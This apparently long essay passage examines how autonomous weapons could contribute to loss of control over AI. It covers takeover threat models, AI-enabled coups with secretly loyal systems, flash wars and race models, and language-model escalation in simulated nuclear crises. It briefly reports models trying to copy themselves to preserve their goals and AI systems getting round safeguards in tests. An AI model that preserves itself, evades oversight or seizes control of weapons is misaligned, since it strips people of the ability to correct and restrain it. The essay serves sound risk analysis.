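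Ruhl's plan addresses Nicholas's doubt better than a universal treaty does, since it needs far fewer signatures. But it would do less to keep cheap drones from small states and armed groups, and it would give up part of the precedent Aguirre wanted, a limit agreed to by the whole world. Someone mainly worried about nuclear war would therefore have good reason to prefer Ruhl's plan, unlike someone mainly worried about the kind of weapon shown in *Slaughterbots*.

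AI researchers have since revived the argument about war. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024), a position paper for a leading machine-learning conference, argues that these dangers have received little attention compared with superintelligence, although they depend on fewer assumptions about future technology. Its central claim, which Bogosian had tried to answer in 2017, is that replacing soldiers with machines makes offensive war politically easier. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) adds that AI weapons may be unreliable in unfamiliar surroundings and may gradually weaken human oversight.

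Aguirre had argued that a treaty was achievable partly because there was still little commercial interest in autonomous weapons, an assumption that the war in Ukraine has made look out of date. Companies now compete to supply armies with autonomous systems, and Founders Pledge reported in 2026 that Ukrainian drones could kill a soldier for around $1,000. Bogosian had warned Aguirre that agreement would become harder as the weapons proved more useful in battle. The case for acting early was therefore stronger in 2020 than most effective altruists recognised, even if a treaty would have been difficult then too.

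Founders Pledge considers a smaller agreement more promising. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Founders Pledge had funded talks between American and Chinese experts beforehand and believes the talks helped, though as a funder it has an interest in thinking so. The statement shows that the two rivals can agree on a limit to military AI. But neither was known to want a machine in charge of its nuclear weapons, so they gave up far less than they would by renouncing autonomous drones.

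## How could autonomous weapons contribute to losing control of AI?

Aguirre's arithmetic is about nuclear war, which would be a catastrophe even if every AI stayed obedient. Losing control of AI is a separate risk, and researchers have described four ways autonomous weapons might increase it. A misaligned AI could take command of weapons it could not have built itself. Machines could replace the soldiers and police who might refuse to help someone seize power. Opposing weapons could fight each other faster than people can intervene. Military rivalry could also push the developers of AGI to neglect safety.

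### An AI that takes command of existing weapons

The superintelligence Bostrom describes would not need weapons built by people, but an AI only about as capable as the best human experts might. It could plan a campaign and write software, but it would depend on existing weapons, most of which are useless without a crew. An AI that broke into the computers of an autonomous tank could order it to move and fire, while in an ordinary tank it would still have to persuade the people inside to drive and load the gun.

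Several people raised this possibility in the 2010s. Freitas-Groff wanted to keep lethal weapons away from any AI smarter than people. Turchin and Denkenberger expected an AI with rivals to seek weapons to fight or bargain with. Such an AI might get weapons by hacking into an army's systems, or the army might put it in charge of them.

In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours, Scharre described some of what an AI would need for a break-in. He said that some malicious software already copies itself and takes over other computers to gain processing power, and that language models have occasionally tried to copy themselves to preserve their goals. He thought models still lacked the necessary skill at software engineering but was sure they would gain it, and they have since become much better at it. Scharre was worried about malware that adapts like a virus, not about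 stolen drones, but an AI would need the same skills to steal drones.

In 2019, Bogosian gave three reasons not to worry much about hijacking. Remote-controlled robots are probably easier to hijack than autonomous ones, because they depend on a channel for orders. Armies already have good reason to protect their weapons, since an enemy would try to hijack them too. And a machine that could apply complicated rules of engagement would probably treat a strange order as suspect. The first two reasons are sound, but the third assumes that a machine good at its job is also hard to deceive. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation* (2025), Riley Simmons-Edler and colleagues list vulnerability to deliberate manipulation among the well-known weaknesses of modern AI.

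An AI would not need to steal weapons if an army put it in charge. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list American software that already coordinates swarms of drones, and Defense Llama, a language model whose makers have demonstrated it for command and targeting. They want to ban "AI generals", systems that give orders to human soldiers, mainly because such systems make things up and people trust them too readily. An AI general would not need robots as long as the soldiers obeyed it. This resembles the gradual loss of control that Christiano described in 2019.

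Autonomous weapons could help a misaligned AI take power by reducing the number of human helpers it needs. Any helper might refuse or raise the alarm, and few people would knowingly fight for a machine against their own community. The AI would still need people to charge, arm and repair the drones, so if it seized today's drones it could do great damage but could hardly hold on to power with them alone. Without such weapons, it would still be misaligned and could hire mercenaries or pay a laboratory to make a pathogen, so someone worried about a takeover might do more good by securing computers and laboratories.

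No incident or experiment has tested this danger directly. Its importance depends on how long AI will be able to command an army before it can build a better one.

### Machines that replace people who might refuse

Bogosian's 2019 post defended autonomous weapons, but one of its main conclusions was that people worried about them should pay less attention to accidents and moral dilemmas, and more to who would control the weapons in a struggle for power inside a country. He thought this question was more important and more neglected.

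Rulers depend on people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. Bogosian pointed out that soldiers who broke with their governments had helped the 2018 revolutions in Sudan and Armenia, and that the police and army had made Bolivia's president, Evo Morales, step down in 2019. Machines built to obey the head of state would have kept following orders. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), autonomous weapons would also remove a human check on wars between countries, where soldiers' refusals, sympathy for civilians and exhaustion have limited the violence.

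Bogosian was unsure of the overall effect. He thought autocrats might misjudge the machines, since armies that fight from inside vehicles tend to alienate the population and do worse against insurgents. An automated army would also have fewer people to spare in a crisis. For example, a ruler can send the crew of an air-defence gun to guard the palace gates, but an automatic gun can't do that job. He also thought some rebellions make a country worse. But he judged the possible harms more severe than the benefits, and saw a significant risk that the weapons would make governments more autocratic.

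In April 2025 three researchers at Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, extended this argument from weapons to AI in general. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that anyone who wants to seize a country has always needed the cooperation of many other people, and that advanced AI could do those people's work in government offices as well as in the army. They described three dangers:

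- A head of state or a company's chief executive could make AI systems loyal to one person instead of to the law.
- Someone involved in building an AI could give it a secret loyalty, which tests might fail to reveal and which it might pass on to the systems it helps to build.
- A small group could keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to plan, persuade, hack or design weapons.

Autonomous weapons make the first two much more dangerous, because a disloyal machine can do more if it is armed than if it only does office work. The plotters would not need a wholly robotic army. The Forethought researchers noted that a few battalions have been enough for past coups when the rest of the army did not intervene.

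The evidence for this danger is better than for hijacking, because many coups and revolutions have succeeded or failed depending on whether soldiers obeyed. The evidence is still indirect, since nobody has yet tried a coup with autonomous weapons.

In a coup of this kind, the machines would do what the plotters wanted, like the drones in *Slaughterbots*, so the coup would not in itself be a loss of control over AI. But the plotters would have to trust an AI with a great deal of force while removing the people who could have kept it in check. If the AI had goals of its own, it would be well placed to pursue them. Even if it conquered the country and then handed over power, this would be a very late test of whether it was aligned with the person giving the orders, and not a conclusive one, because an AI waiting for a better opportunity could do the same.

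Machines might also refuse orders to commit atrocities more reliably than people. Bogosian thought that the people who carried out the worst mass killings had seldom objected to their orders, and that many had also committed cruelties they weren't ordered to commit, such as rape. A machine would have no impulse to do this, and its designers could program it not to attack civilians. He supported a rule that autonomous weapons must never target their own country's people. The Forethought researchers also wanted military AI to refuse unlawful orders, outside experts to check it for secret loyalties, and armies to buy it from several developers.

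Such safeguards could work well in a country where courts and a parliament can inspect the software. But a ruler who controls the software can remove a safeguard from every machine at once, but would have to overcome soldiers' consciences one person at a time.

### Wars too fast for people to stop

A "flash war" would be the military equivalent of the stock-market flash crashes that Bogosian had used as a comparison. Opposing autonomous weapons would respond to each other and escalate a small clash into a large one before anyone could intervene.

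Scharre expected the danger to develop from the automatic missile defences that warships already have. He told Rodriguez that over several decades automated fighting might spread from ships under attack to a whole front line, with thousands of drones on each side. Commanders, like coaches on the sidelines, could change the general plan but not intervene in time. Stock exchanges have added circuit breakers, which suspend trading when prices move too violently. Scharre saw no good equivalent for war, because nobody can suspend the fighting.

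Most senior American officers say they want to keep people in control. But Scharre quoted Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, asking what the United States would do if its rivals used machines whose decisions were bad but "faster". Aguirre had described the same competitive pressure in 2020.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which countries guard their borders with millions of drones programmed with red lines. When one drone crosses a line, the other side's drones automatically respond by crossing a more serious one, and the responses escalate until the war kills almost everyone. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives a real example of the willingness to automate such responses. In 2014, a leak revealed that the US National Security Agency was developing MonsterMind, a system to detect and block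 cyberattacks without human involvement. Blocking an attack is much less dangerous than retaliating, but if several countries automated retaliation, a false alarm could start a war.

The largest danger is that such a war would become nuclear. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) points out that a country losing a conventional war at machine speed might be tempted to use nuclear weapons before it was too late. It adds that autonomous systems might sometimes give leaders more time instead. In *Military Artificial Intelligence as Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (2022), Matthijs Maas, Kayla Lucero-Matteucci and Di Cooke compared this danger with swarms of the kind Russell feared. They judged swarms unlikely to cause a global catastrophe in the near term, because they would be hard to produce in sufficient numbers and too expensive compared with existing weapons of mass destruction. They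 thought AI in and around nuclear forces was considerably more dangerous, and described six ways it could make escalation more likely.

Their judgment suggests that much of the danger lies in software that no treaty on autonomous weapons would cover, such as a program that warns of an attack. Scharre doubted that anyone could test such a program properly. Engineers can test a self-driving car on real roads, but nobody has data on a surprise nuclear attack. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a computer system called VRYAN to estimate how likely an American attack was from signs such as the amount of blood in blood banks. The KGB judged its agents by how much information they sent in, so the agents filed bogus reports.

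The main reason to doubt that flash wars will happen is that automatic defences have existed for some forty years without starting one. That record is limited evidence, though, because armies have rarely let these defences fire automatically in combat. When American Patriot missile batteries were used in combat in 2003, they were involved in several friendly-fire incidents. Bogosian argued that even a clash between machines need not become a war if governments have time to think afterwards. Scharre himself thought that armies would adopt the technology slowly, and that drones in Ukraine had made the front line more static because neither side could gather troops for an assault unseen.

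Gubrud pointed out that people could lose control of a war fought with autonomous weapons even if every machine followed its program. This failure is different from the control problem, but the two may be connected. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) notes that conflict makes humanity less able to deal with other global dangers. Governments at war would be unlikely to cooperate on a misaligned AI, and might be unwilling to switch off one that was helping them win.

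### Language models in simulated crises

Since 2024 researchers have tested how AI behaves when it makes a government's decisions in a crisis. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. In each simulation a single model played eight invented countries for 14 days. Every day the model chose actions for each country from a list of 27, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack, and another program described the consequences. Each simulation began in peacetime, after an invasion or after a cyberattack.

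All five models escalated at first, and none reduced tensions over the course of a simulation. Peaceful actions were still more common than aggressive ones, and nuclear attacks were rare. The version of GPT-4 that escalated most was the only model not further trained on people's ratings of its answers.

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter replied that ordinary users could prevent much of this escalation. They repeated the peacetime simulation with a small model that had less safety training, and scored each country's actions from −2 for peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. The average score fell from 6.37 to 3.33 when they almost eliminated the randomness in the model's answers, and to 2.76 when they asked it to think about de-escalation before it acted. With that instruction, it never used nuclear weapons.

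This shows that some of the aggression came from careless use of the models. But tensions still rose over the 14 days, though more slowly, and Elbaum and Panter tested only one model. A government that wanted to look tough could also give a model the opposite instruction.

In a more demanding test, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals in 21 games, with 329 turns in all (*AI Arms and Influence*, 2026). On each turn, both sides announced what they would do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They had 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one, and the other side could not tell that it was accidental.

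Claude used nuclear weapons on the battlefield, or went further, in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war happened three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because an accident escalated an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2. When one side made a nuclear threat or attack, the other backed down only 25 per cent of the time. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved some kind of concession.

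GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. A safety test without a deadline would therefore have made the model look much more cautious than it was with a deadline.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at CSIS and the AI company Scale AI, found much more restraint. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation. The researchers varied which country the model advised and how they described the danger, which produced 9,514 questions. Eight models answered each question five times. On the escalation questions, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

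Threats were more common. Models threatened or used nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of their answers on escalation. The average was 31 per cent when the model advised North Korea and 10 per cent when it advised the United States. Models gave the same answer to an escalation question all five times in only 43 per cent of cases, and in 24 per cent they chose a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others.

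GPT-5.2 took part in both experiments, so differences between models cannot fully explain the contrast. The results differ partly because Payne counted games, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. A model with a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them in about 27 per cent of games of average length. Payne's rates were still two to three times as high as that. His models faced rivals that kept escalating, in a contest that one side had to win. Jensen and colleagues asked for a single decision and never showed the model what followed. Real crises share some features with both experiments, so neither rate predicts what a model would do in a real crisis.

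Systematic comparisons between models and people in realistic crisis simulations also remain scarce, according to *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), and Jensen and colleagues did not give their questions to people. Payne cites an earlier simulation of a crisis between the United States and China in which the models were more aggressive than national-security experts.

None of these experiments tested speed, the main element of a flash war. They are more relevant to a government that relies on a language model for advice, and instability is a serious problem even in that case. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that two countries could sign an arms-control agreement while each used an AI to make decisions, and that nobody has a way to verify that such an AI will not escalate catastrophically.

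### A race that weakens safety work

Autonomous weapons might also affect AGI indirectly, if military competition made AGI developers hurry. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013), from FHI, presents the best-known model of such a race, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

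A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins. If *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how able anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, so it gains ε*se*/μ. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster, which costs it ε/*n*. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at:

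*s* = μ/(*en*)

The teams choose complete safety if μ is at least as large as *en*. Danger therefore rises with the number of teams and their enmity, and falls when ability matters more than cutting corners.

The surprising result is about information. The table uses Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with μ set to 1, which means the greatest possible advantage in ability equals the advantage from abandoning safety altogether.

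| Teams | Enmity | Disaster if teams know nobody's ability | Disaster if each knows only its own | Disaster if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous because teams use it to decide when to take risks. A team will cut safety to compensate if it knows it is weak, or to stay ahead if it knows a rival is close behind.

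Bogosian had cited this model as a reason not to worry about military secrecy, but it supports him less than he suggested. Under secrecy, a laboratory knows its own ability but its rivals do not, so the right comparison is between the last two columns of the table. There, secrecy makes no difference when enmity is complete and makes a disaster more likely when enmity is lower. Secrecy does lower the risk when enmity is complete and ability matters more than in the table. With two teams and μ at 2, the risk is 33 per cent with secrecy and 42 per cent without.

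Armstrong and colleagues also warned that secrecy can make it hard for teams to trust each other, and trust is one way to reduce enmity. In their model, two fully informed teams with an enmity of 0.5 have a lower risk of disaster than two completely ignorant teams with an enmity of 1. Openness could therefore make the race safer overall if it led to enough trust.

The model doesn't include weapons or armies. It applies to autonomous weapons only if competition over them increases enmity, brings in more teams or makes speed more valuable, and it provides no evidence that this happens. It also assumes that safety always slows a team down, but a company that needs reliable products has some reason to invest in safety even during a race.

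In a 2025 paper, Simmons-Edler and colleagues described how military competition might affect AI research. Governments do not know how useful AI weapons will be, so they may spend heavily for fear of falling behind, and their rivals may do the same. Because the same methods serve civilian and military purposes, governments also have a reason to restrict what researchers publish, where they travel and whom they work with. Simmons-Edler and colleagues had already warned of such restrictions in a 2024 position paper. In 2025 they added that a rush to adapt general AI models for military use could encourage armies to deploy them too early, especially in secret projects that outsiders cannot examine.

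Some of this has begun. The United States restricts exports of AI chips, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite proposals to set up military AI centres in American universities, as well as China's policy of combining civilian and military research. These examples show growing military involvement in AI, but they don't show that safety work on AGI has weakened. The chip restrictions may even slow some competitors.

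Scharre gave the best reason to doubt that autonomous weapons are driving the race to build AGI. He told Rodriguez that the United States and China are not in a military AI arms race in the usual academic sense of two rivals spending abnormally large amounts on their militaries. He cited a Bloomberg estimate that AI accounted for about 1 per cent of the Pentagon's budget. He also thought the American military was five to ten years behind the leading companies in its use of AI, so the real contest was over which military could use the technology well. If he is right, companies would be racing to build AGI even if nobody were building autonomous weapons. Fear of a rival country can still make that race less safe, though that fear is more about the rival's AGI than its drones.

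### What a ban on weapons that target people would change

Scharre thought armies had too much to gain from autonomous weapons to accept a complete ban. He said a ban on those that target people might be achievable, because they are less useful in war than weapons against tanks or ships, and more people find them repugnant. The Red Cross had asked for a similar ban, and FLI promoted it in the second *Slaughterbots* film.

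| Danger | What the ban would prevent | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| **A misaligned AI takes command of weapons** | Large stocks of machines built to hunt people | Autonomous weapons against vehicles, ships and aircraft; remote-controlled drones; AI that commands soldiers |
| **Machines replace people who might refuse** | Lawful possession of machines that shoot people without an operator | Remote-controlled weapons with a few loyal operators; surveillance; AI in government offices |
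| **Flash war** | Clashes between machines that hunt soldiers | Missiles, aircraft, ships and cyberweapons; AI in nuclear warning and advice |
| **A careless race to AGI** | Little, unless the treaty reduces distrust | Competition between companies and between states |

The ban would do most to preserve people's power to refuse, but only if it also covered domestic use. The CCW deals with armed conflict, so a treaty negotiated under it might leave a government free to use the weapons against its own citizens. Human Rights Watch based its 2025 argument on human rights law partly for this reason. A ruler planning a coup would not respect a treaty, but a ban would make it harder to find a factory already making the weapons.

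The ban would offer weaker protection against a misaligned AI. A drone that can find and attack a truck mainly needs new software to attack a person, and an AI able to take command of an army could probably write that software. Limits on weight or explosive charge would be harder to undo because they apply to the drone's hardware.

The ban mostly misses the weapons most relevant to a flash war, because the fastest and most dangerous exchanges would be between machines that attack other machines. The Campaign's original demand that a person decide on each attack would reach much further, since it would slow those exchanges to human speed. Armies would resist the demand most strongly for these weapons, because speed is the main reason they want autonomy.

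Nuclear weapons need rules of their own. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of any decision to use them. Scharre wanted the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to agree on what "control" means. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would also ban AI from advising on nuclear strategy, or at least restrict it tightly, because a leader who makes the final decision may still rely on a machine's account of what is happening.

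## Do governments and AI companies treat the two as one problem?

Governments mostly discuss autonomous weapons and loss of control over AI in separate meetings, and two UN General Assembly resolutions keep the subjects apart. *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, adopted in December 2024, does not cover civilian AI. *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) set the rules for a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on how to govern it, and limited both to "the non-military domain". The panel can therefore study whether an AI might escape its developers, but not the consequences if an army had armed that AI.

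Aguirre noticed in 2020 that international bodies left military questions out of their work on AI because that made agreement easier. The drawback is that companies and armies increasingly use the same chips and models. UN Secretary-General António Guterres raised "killer robots" anyway at the Global Dialogue's first meeting, in Geneva in July 2026, according to Global Issues' *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026).

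### Summits, reports and laws on advanced AI

In November 2023 Britain held the first of a series of summits on advanced AI, the one that Amnesty criticised. There, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which covers the most capable general-purpose models. The declaration raises the problem of keeping these models in line with human intent and expresses special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology, but it does not mention autonomous weapons.

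At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ministers issued a statement warning of AI that could help people outside governments make chemical or biological weapons, and of AI that evades human oversight. Concern about weapons at these summits has mostly been about chatbots that might help someone make a pathogen, rather than drones that might choose their own targets. Military AI has its own series of summits, which began in The Hague in February 2023 and also met in Seoul in 2024.

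The *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of the Bletchley summit, has the same emphasis. Its first full edition, published in January 2025, has sections on cyberattacks, biological and chemical attacks, and loss of control, but none on autonomous weapons. One reason is that the report covers general-purpose AI, while the software that steers a drone to its target usually does nothing else. That scope is harder to defend now that armies use general-purpose models to plan operations. Bengio, who chairs the report, supports a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, so the omission does not reflect indifference on his part.

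The EU's AI Act of 2024 exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. Its preamble justifies the exemption on the grounds that member states are responsible for their own security and that international law is a more suitable framework for AI that uses lethal force. Humanitarian law still applies to these weapons, as it does to all weapons, but the EU was leaving any new rules to negotiators in Geneva, who had not yet agreed to write them.

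### The treaty talks from 2014 to 2026

After three years of informal meetings under the CCW, a formal group of government experts took over the discussions in 2017. In 2019 the member states adopted eleven non-binding guiding principles, including one that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. A review conference in 2021 ended without a decision to negotiate a treaty, and in 2023 the members asked the experts only to draw up elements of a possible instrument before the next review conference, in 2026.

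Because any CCW member can block a proposal, supporters of a treaty also went to the General Assembly, which decides by vote. It adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, and another a year later by 166 to 3. The votes showed broad support for action but did not commit any state to a treaty.

The talks did not take up the compromise that Tegmark's guests had discussed in 2019, a ban on small anti-personnel weapons only. Such a ban would have been easier to check than a rule about human control, because an inspector can weigh a drone and its explosive but can't tell by looking at the drone whether a person will decide on its attacks. But the diplomats were discussing human control and humanitarian law, and large autonomous weapons raise the same questions about these as small ones.

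In September 2026 the experts agreed on their set of elements, and more than 70 states declared themselves willing to start negotiating in November. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reported that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol due at that year's annual meeting. Their proposal did not list specific prohibitions, so it left open which weapons to ban.

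The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Guterres, who had called in 2023 for states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026, urged delegates to move towards negotiating one with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'* (2026). Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A clear majority nevertheless supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes how the text then changed.

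| Stage | What states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| **Early in the week** | Negotiate | A legally binding protocol |
| **Thursday evening** | Negotiate, or "consider and formulate" | A protocol, or one or more "instruments" |
| **Friday afternoon** | Negotiate | A "framework protocol" that would mainly codify existing law, with new rules "where appropriate" |
| **Saturday, about 2:00** | Negotiate by consensus | An instrument with prohibitions and restrictions, of undecided legal force |
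| **Saturday, 3:30** | "Elaborate" by consensus | An instrument of undecided legal force, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Løvold blamed Russia for the last changes, and both Russia and the United States for weakening the text. He writes for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, and part of his account relies on what delegates reportedly said about a closed meeting. Other activists made the same accusation, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

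Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", while the Campaign criticized a "watered-down mandate". Both descriptions are fair, because states have agreed to work on the instrument itself, when the experts' previous task was to list elements of one, but any state can still block the text or prevent it from becoming binding.

In the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), Tegmark responded by asking frustrated governments to take the issue "to an assembly where their voices will be heard". He did not name one, but the UN General Assembly is an obvious candidate because no state has a veto there. A majority could negotiate a treaty without Russia and the United States, as happened with the landmine treaty, which went ahead without the United States. But the treaty could not oblige them to join,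 and Aguirre had most feared a war between great powers.

The delegates do not seem to have treated the weapons as part of the control problem. They argued about whether the instrument should restate humanitarian law or add to it. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), published days before the conference, made the familiar argument that inaction would leave civilians exposed to fast-changing military technology. The Associated Press reported that Pope Leo XIV and many advocacy groups were presenting the issue as "existential", but it described their aim as controlling the weapons before they became too common to regulate.

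### Statements that tried to cover both

In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people signed a *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, asking governments to agree internationally by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do. The call does not specify the red lines, but its organisers suggested some, listing autonomous weapons and AI control of nuclear weapons alongside AI that copies itself or that people cannot shut down. This comes closer to treating the two subjects together than most official texts do. The organisers still distinguished between what people may use AI for and what an AI may do on its own, much as the 2015 research agenda had separated weapons from superintelligence.

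FLI's 2025 statement on superintelligence has no clause on weapons. Its introduction lists national-security risks along with loss of control and extinction, but its one-sentence demand covers only superintelligence. The statement would therefore not restrict a drone that attacks people unless the drone used superintelligence.

FLI lists a much longer text, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), among its projects. By late 2026 it had 908 individual signatories, including Bengio, Suleyman, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and former Obama adviser Susan Rice. It has 33 short principles and repeats the demand for a ban on superintelligence. The only principle that mentions weapons rules out AI designed to copy itself, improve itself autonomously, resist being shut down or "control weapons of mass destruction". By Russell's argument, a large enough swarm of small drones would be such a weapon,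 but the declaration does not define the term, and most readers would think of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* also has a principle called "Meaningful Human Control", under which people should have the authority and ability to understand, guide, forbid and override AI systems of any kind. Article 36 had earlier used the phrase to ask for a human judgment on every attack. The new meaning covers the control problem better than the old one, but it is weaker on weapons, because a commander who can override a swarm might satisfy it without deciding on any of the swarm's attacks.

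The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) dates the text to a meeting in New Orleans in late January, a month before that year's dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, so the omission was not a response to the dispute. The declaration might have lost some of its more hawkish supporters if it had included a clause against autonomous weapons, but nobody seems to have given this as the reason.

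Nuclear weapons have been easier to address together with AI than autonomous weapons have. In July 2026, participants in an assembly of Nobel laureates at the Vatican adopted a declaration on both nuclear weapons and AI, published as The Elders' *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026). This is also the area in which Biden and Xi had managed to agree. Armies give up much less by limiting AI in nuclear command than by limiting drones they are already buying.

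Both subjects then came up at the UN in New York in the same week. On 21 September 2026, 22 leaders published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). AI systems had recently got round safeguards in tests and broken into real computer systems, and the leaders wanted mandatory testing, shared reporting of serious incidents and perhaps a new international institution. They also wrote that AI must stay under human control and comply with international law. Those requirements would apply to armies too, but the leaders did not mention weapons or military use.

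Guterres discussed both subjects the next day in his last address to world leaders as secretary-general, calling for "responsible pacing" of AI and warning against killer robots. Moyo (2026), in *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate*, reported his view that the central threat was the lack of accountability and oversight, not the technology itself. That concern would apply to both dangers, although he supported separate remedies for them.

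On 23 September, Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Security Council, "We could lose control of the future to AI", according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Amodei asked governments to stop AI from building biological weapons and to agree on common tests for loss of control and misuse. The forum on autonomous weapons that the Future of Life Institute cosponsored took place the same day at Nigeria House, according to the institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026).

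Different governments led the two efforts. Nigeria, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Mexico and the Philippines sponsored the weapons event. None of their leaders was among the 22 who had signed the call on frontier AI two days earlier. Of the seven countries that proposed treaty negotiations in October, only Ireland had signed the call. The governments that had not signed may still have been concerned about advanced AI. The call stayed open for signature, and the head of the European Commission signed it, which gave Austria and Belgium some representation.

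The opponents overlapped more. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure". Two months later, the United States helped weaken the autonomous weapons text in Geneva.

Even FLI, which sponsored the weapons event, responded to the week's news in two separate statements. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed the leaders' concern about advanced AI and asked every country for four things, none of them about weapons: licences that require companies to guarantee safety, legal liability for harm, a halt to the most dangerous research, and the exclusion of unsafe companies from the market. In 2020 he had argued that a weapons treaty would be good practice for governing AGI. One short statement is weak evidence that he had changed his mind, but it does show that FLI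 was presenting the two campaigns separately.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The large AI companies had been loosening their rules on military use. After employees protested against Project Maven in 2018, Google promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped the promise in February 2025. Hassabis, who had signed the 2015 open letter against autonomous weapons, co-wrote the announcement, arguing that democracies should lead in AI. OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024. Both companies' rules concerned injury to people, not AI systems escaping human control.

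Anthropic had accepted military work, but its contracts had never included mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the armed forces and intelligence agencies were using Anthropic's model Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, now insisted on "any lawful use". It threatened to remove Anthropic from its systems, label the company a supply-chain risk, and use the Defense Production Act to force it to drop the two exceptions. Amodei pointed out that the last two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential. He refused the demand on 26 February 2026.

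Amodei refused to support autonomous weapons mainly because he considered them unreliable. He wrote that the best AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" and that Anthropic would not knowingly endanger soldiers or civilians. Without proper oversight, he argued, such weapons could not be trusted to show the judgment of professional troops, and the necessary safeguards did not yet exist. He did not object in principle to a machine that decides to kill. He had offered to help the Pentagon make the systems more reliable, and thought fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. By contrast, he called mass surveillance incompatible with democratic values, however well it worked.

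This puts Amodei closer to Arkin, who agreed in 2009 that autonomous robots were not ready for the battlefield, than to the Campaign. Anthropic's stated objection would not apply to a perfectly reliable weapon, but a campaigner who objects on grounds of human dignity would still reject it.

Amodei did not mention loss of control over AI, although he warned the Security Council about it seven months later and had worried in 2015 about AI planning a country's whole military strategy. Unreliability overlaps with loss of control, since a model that pursues the wrong goal is also unreliable. But an argument about misaligned goals would have applied to much of the other work Claude was doing for the armed forces. That argument might have been awkward to make to a customer, although Amodei gave no reason for leaving it out.

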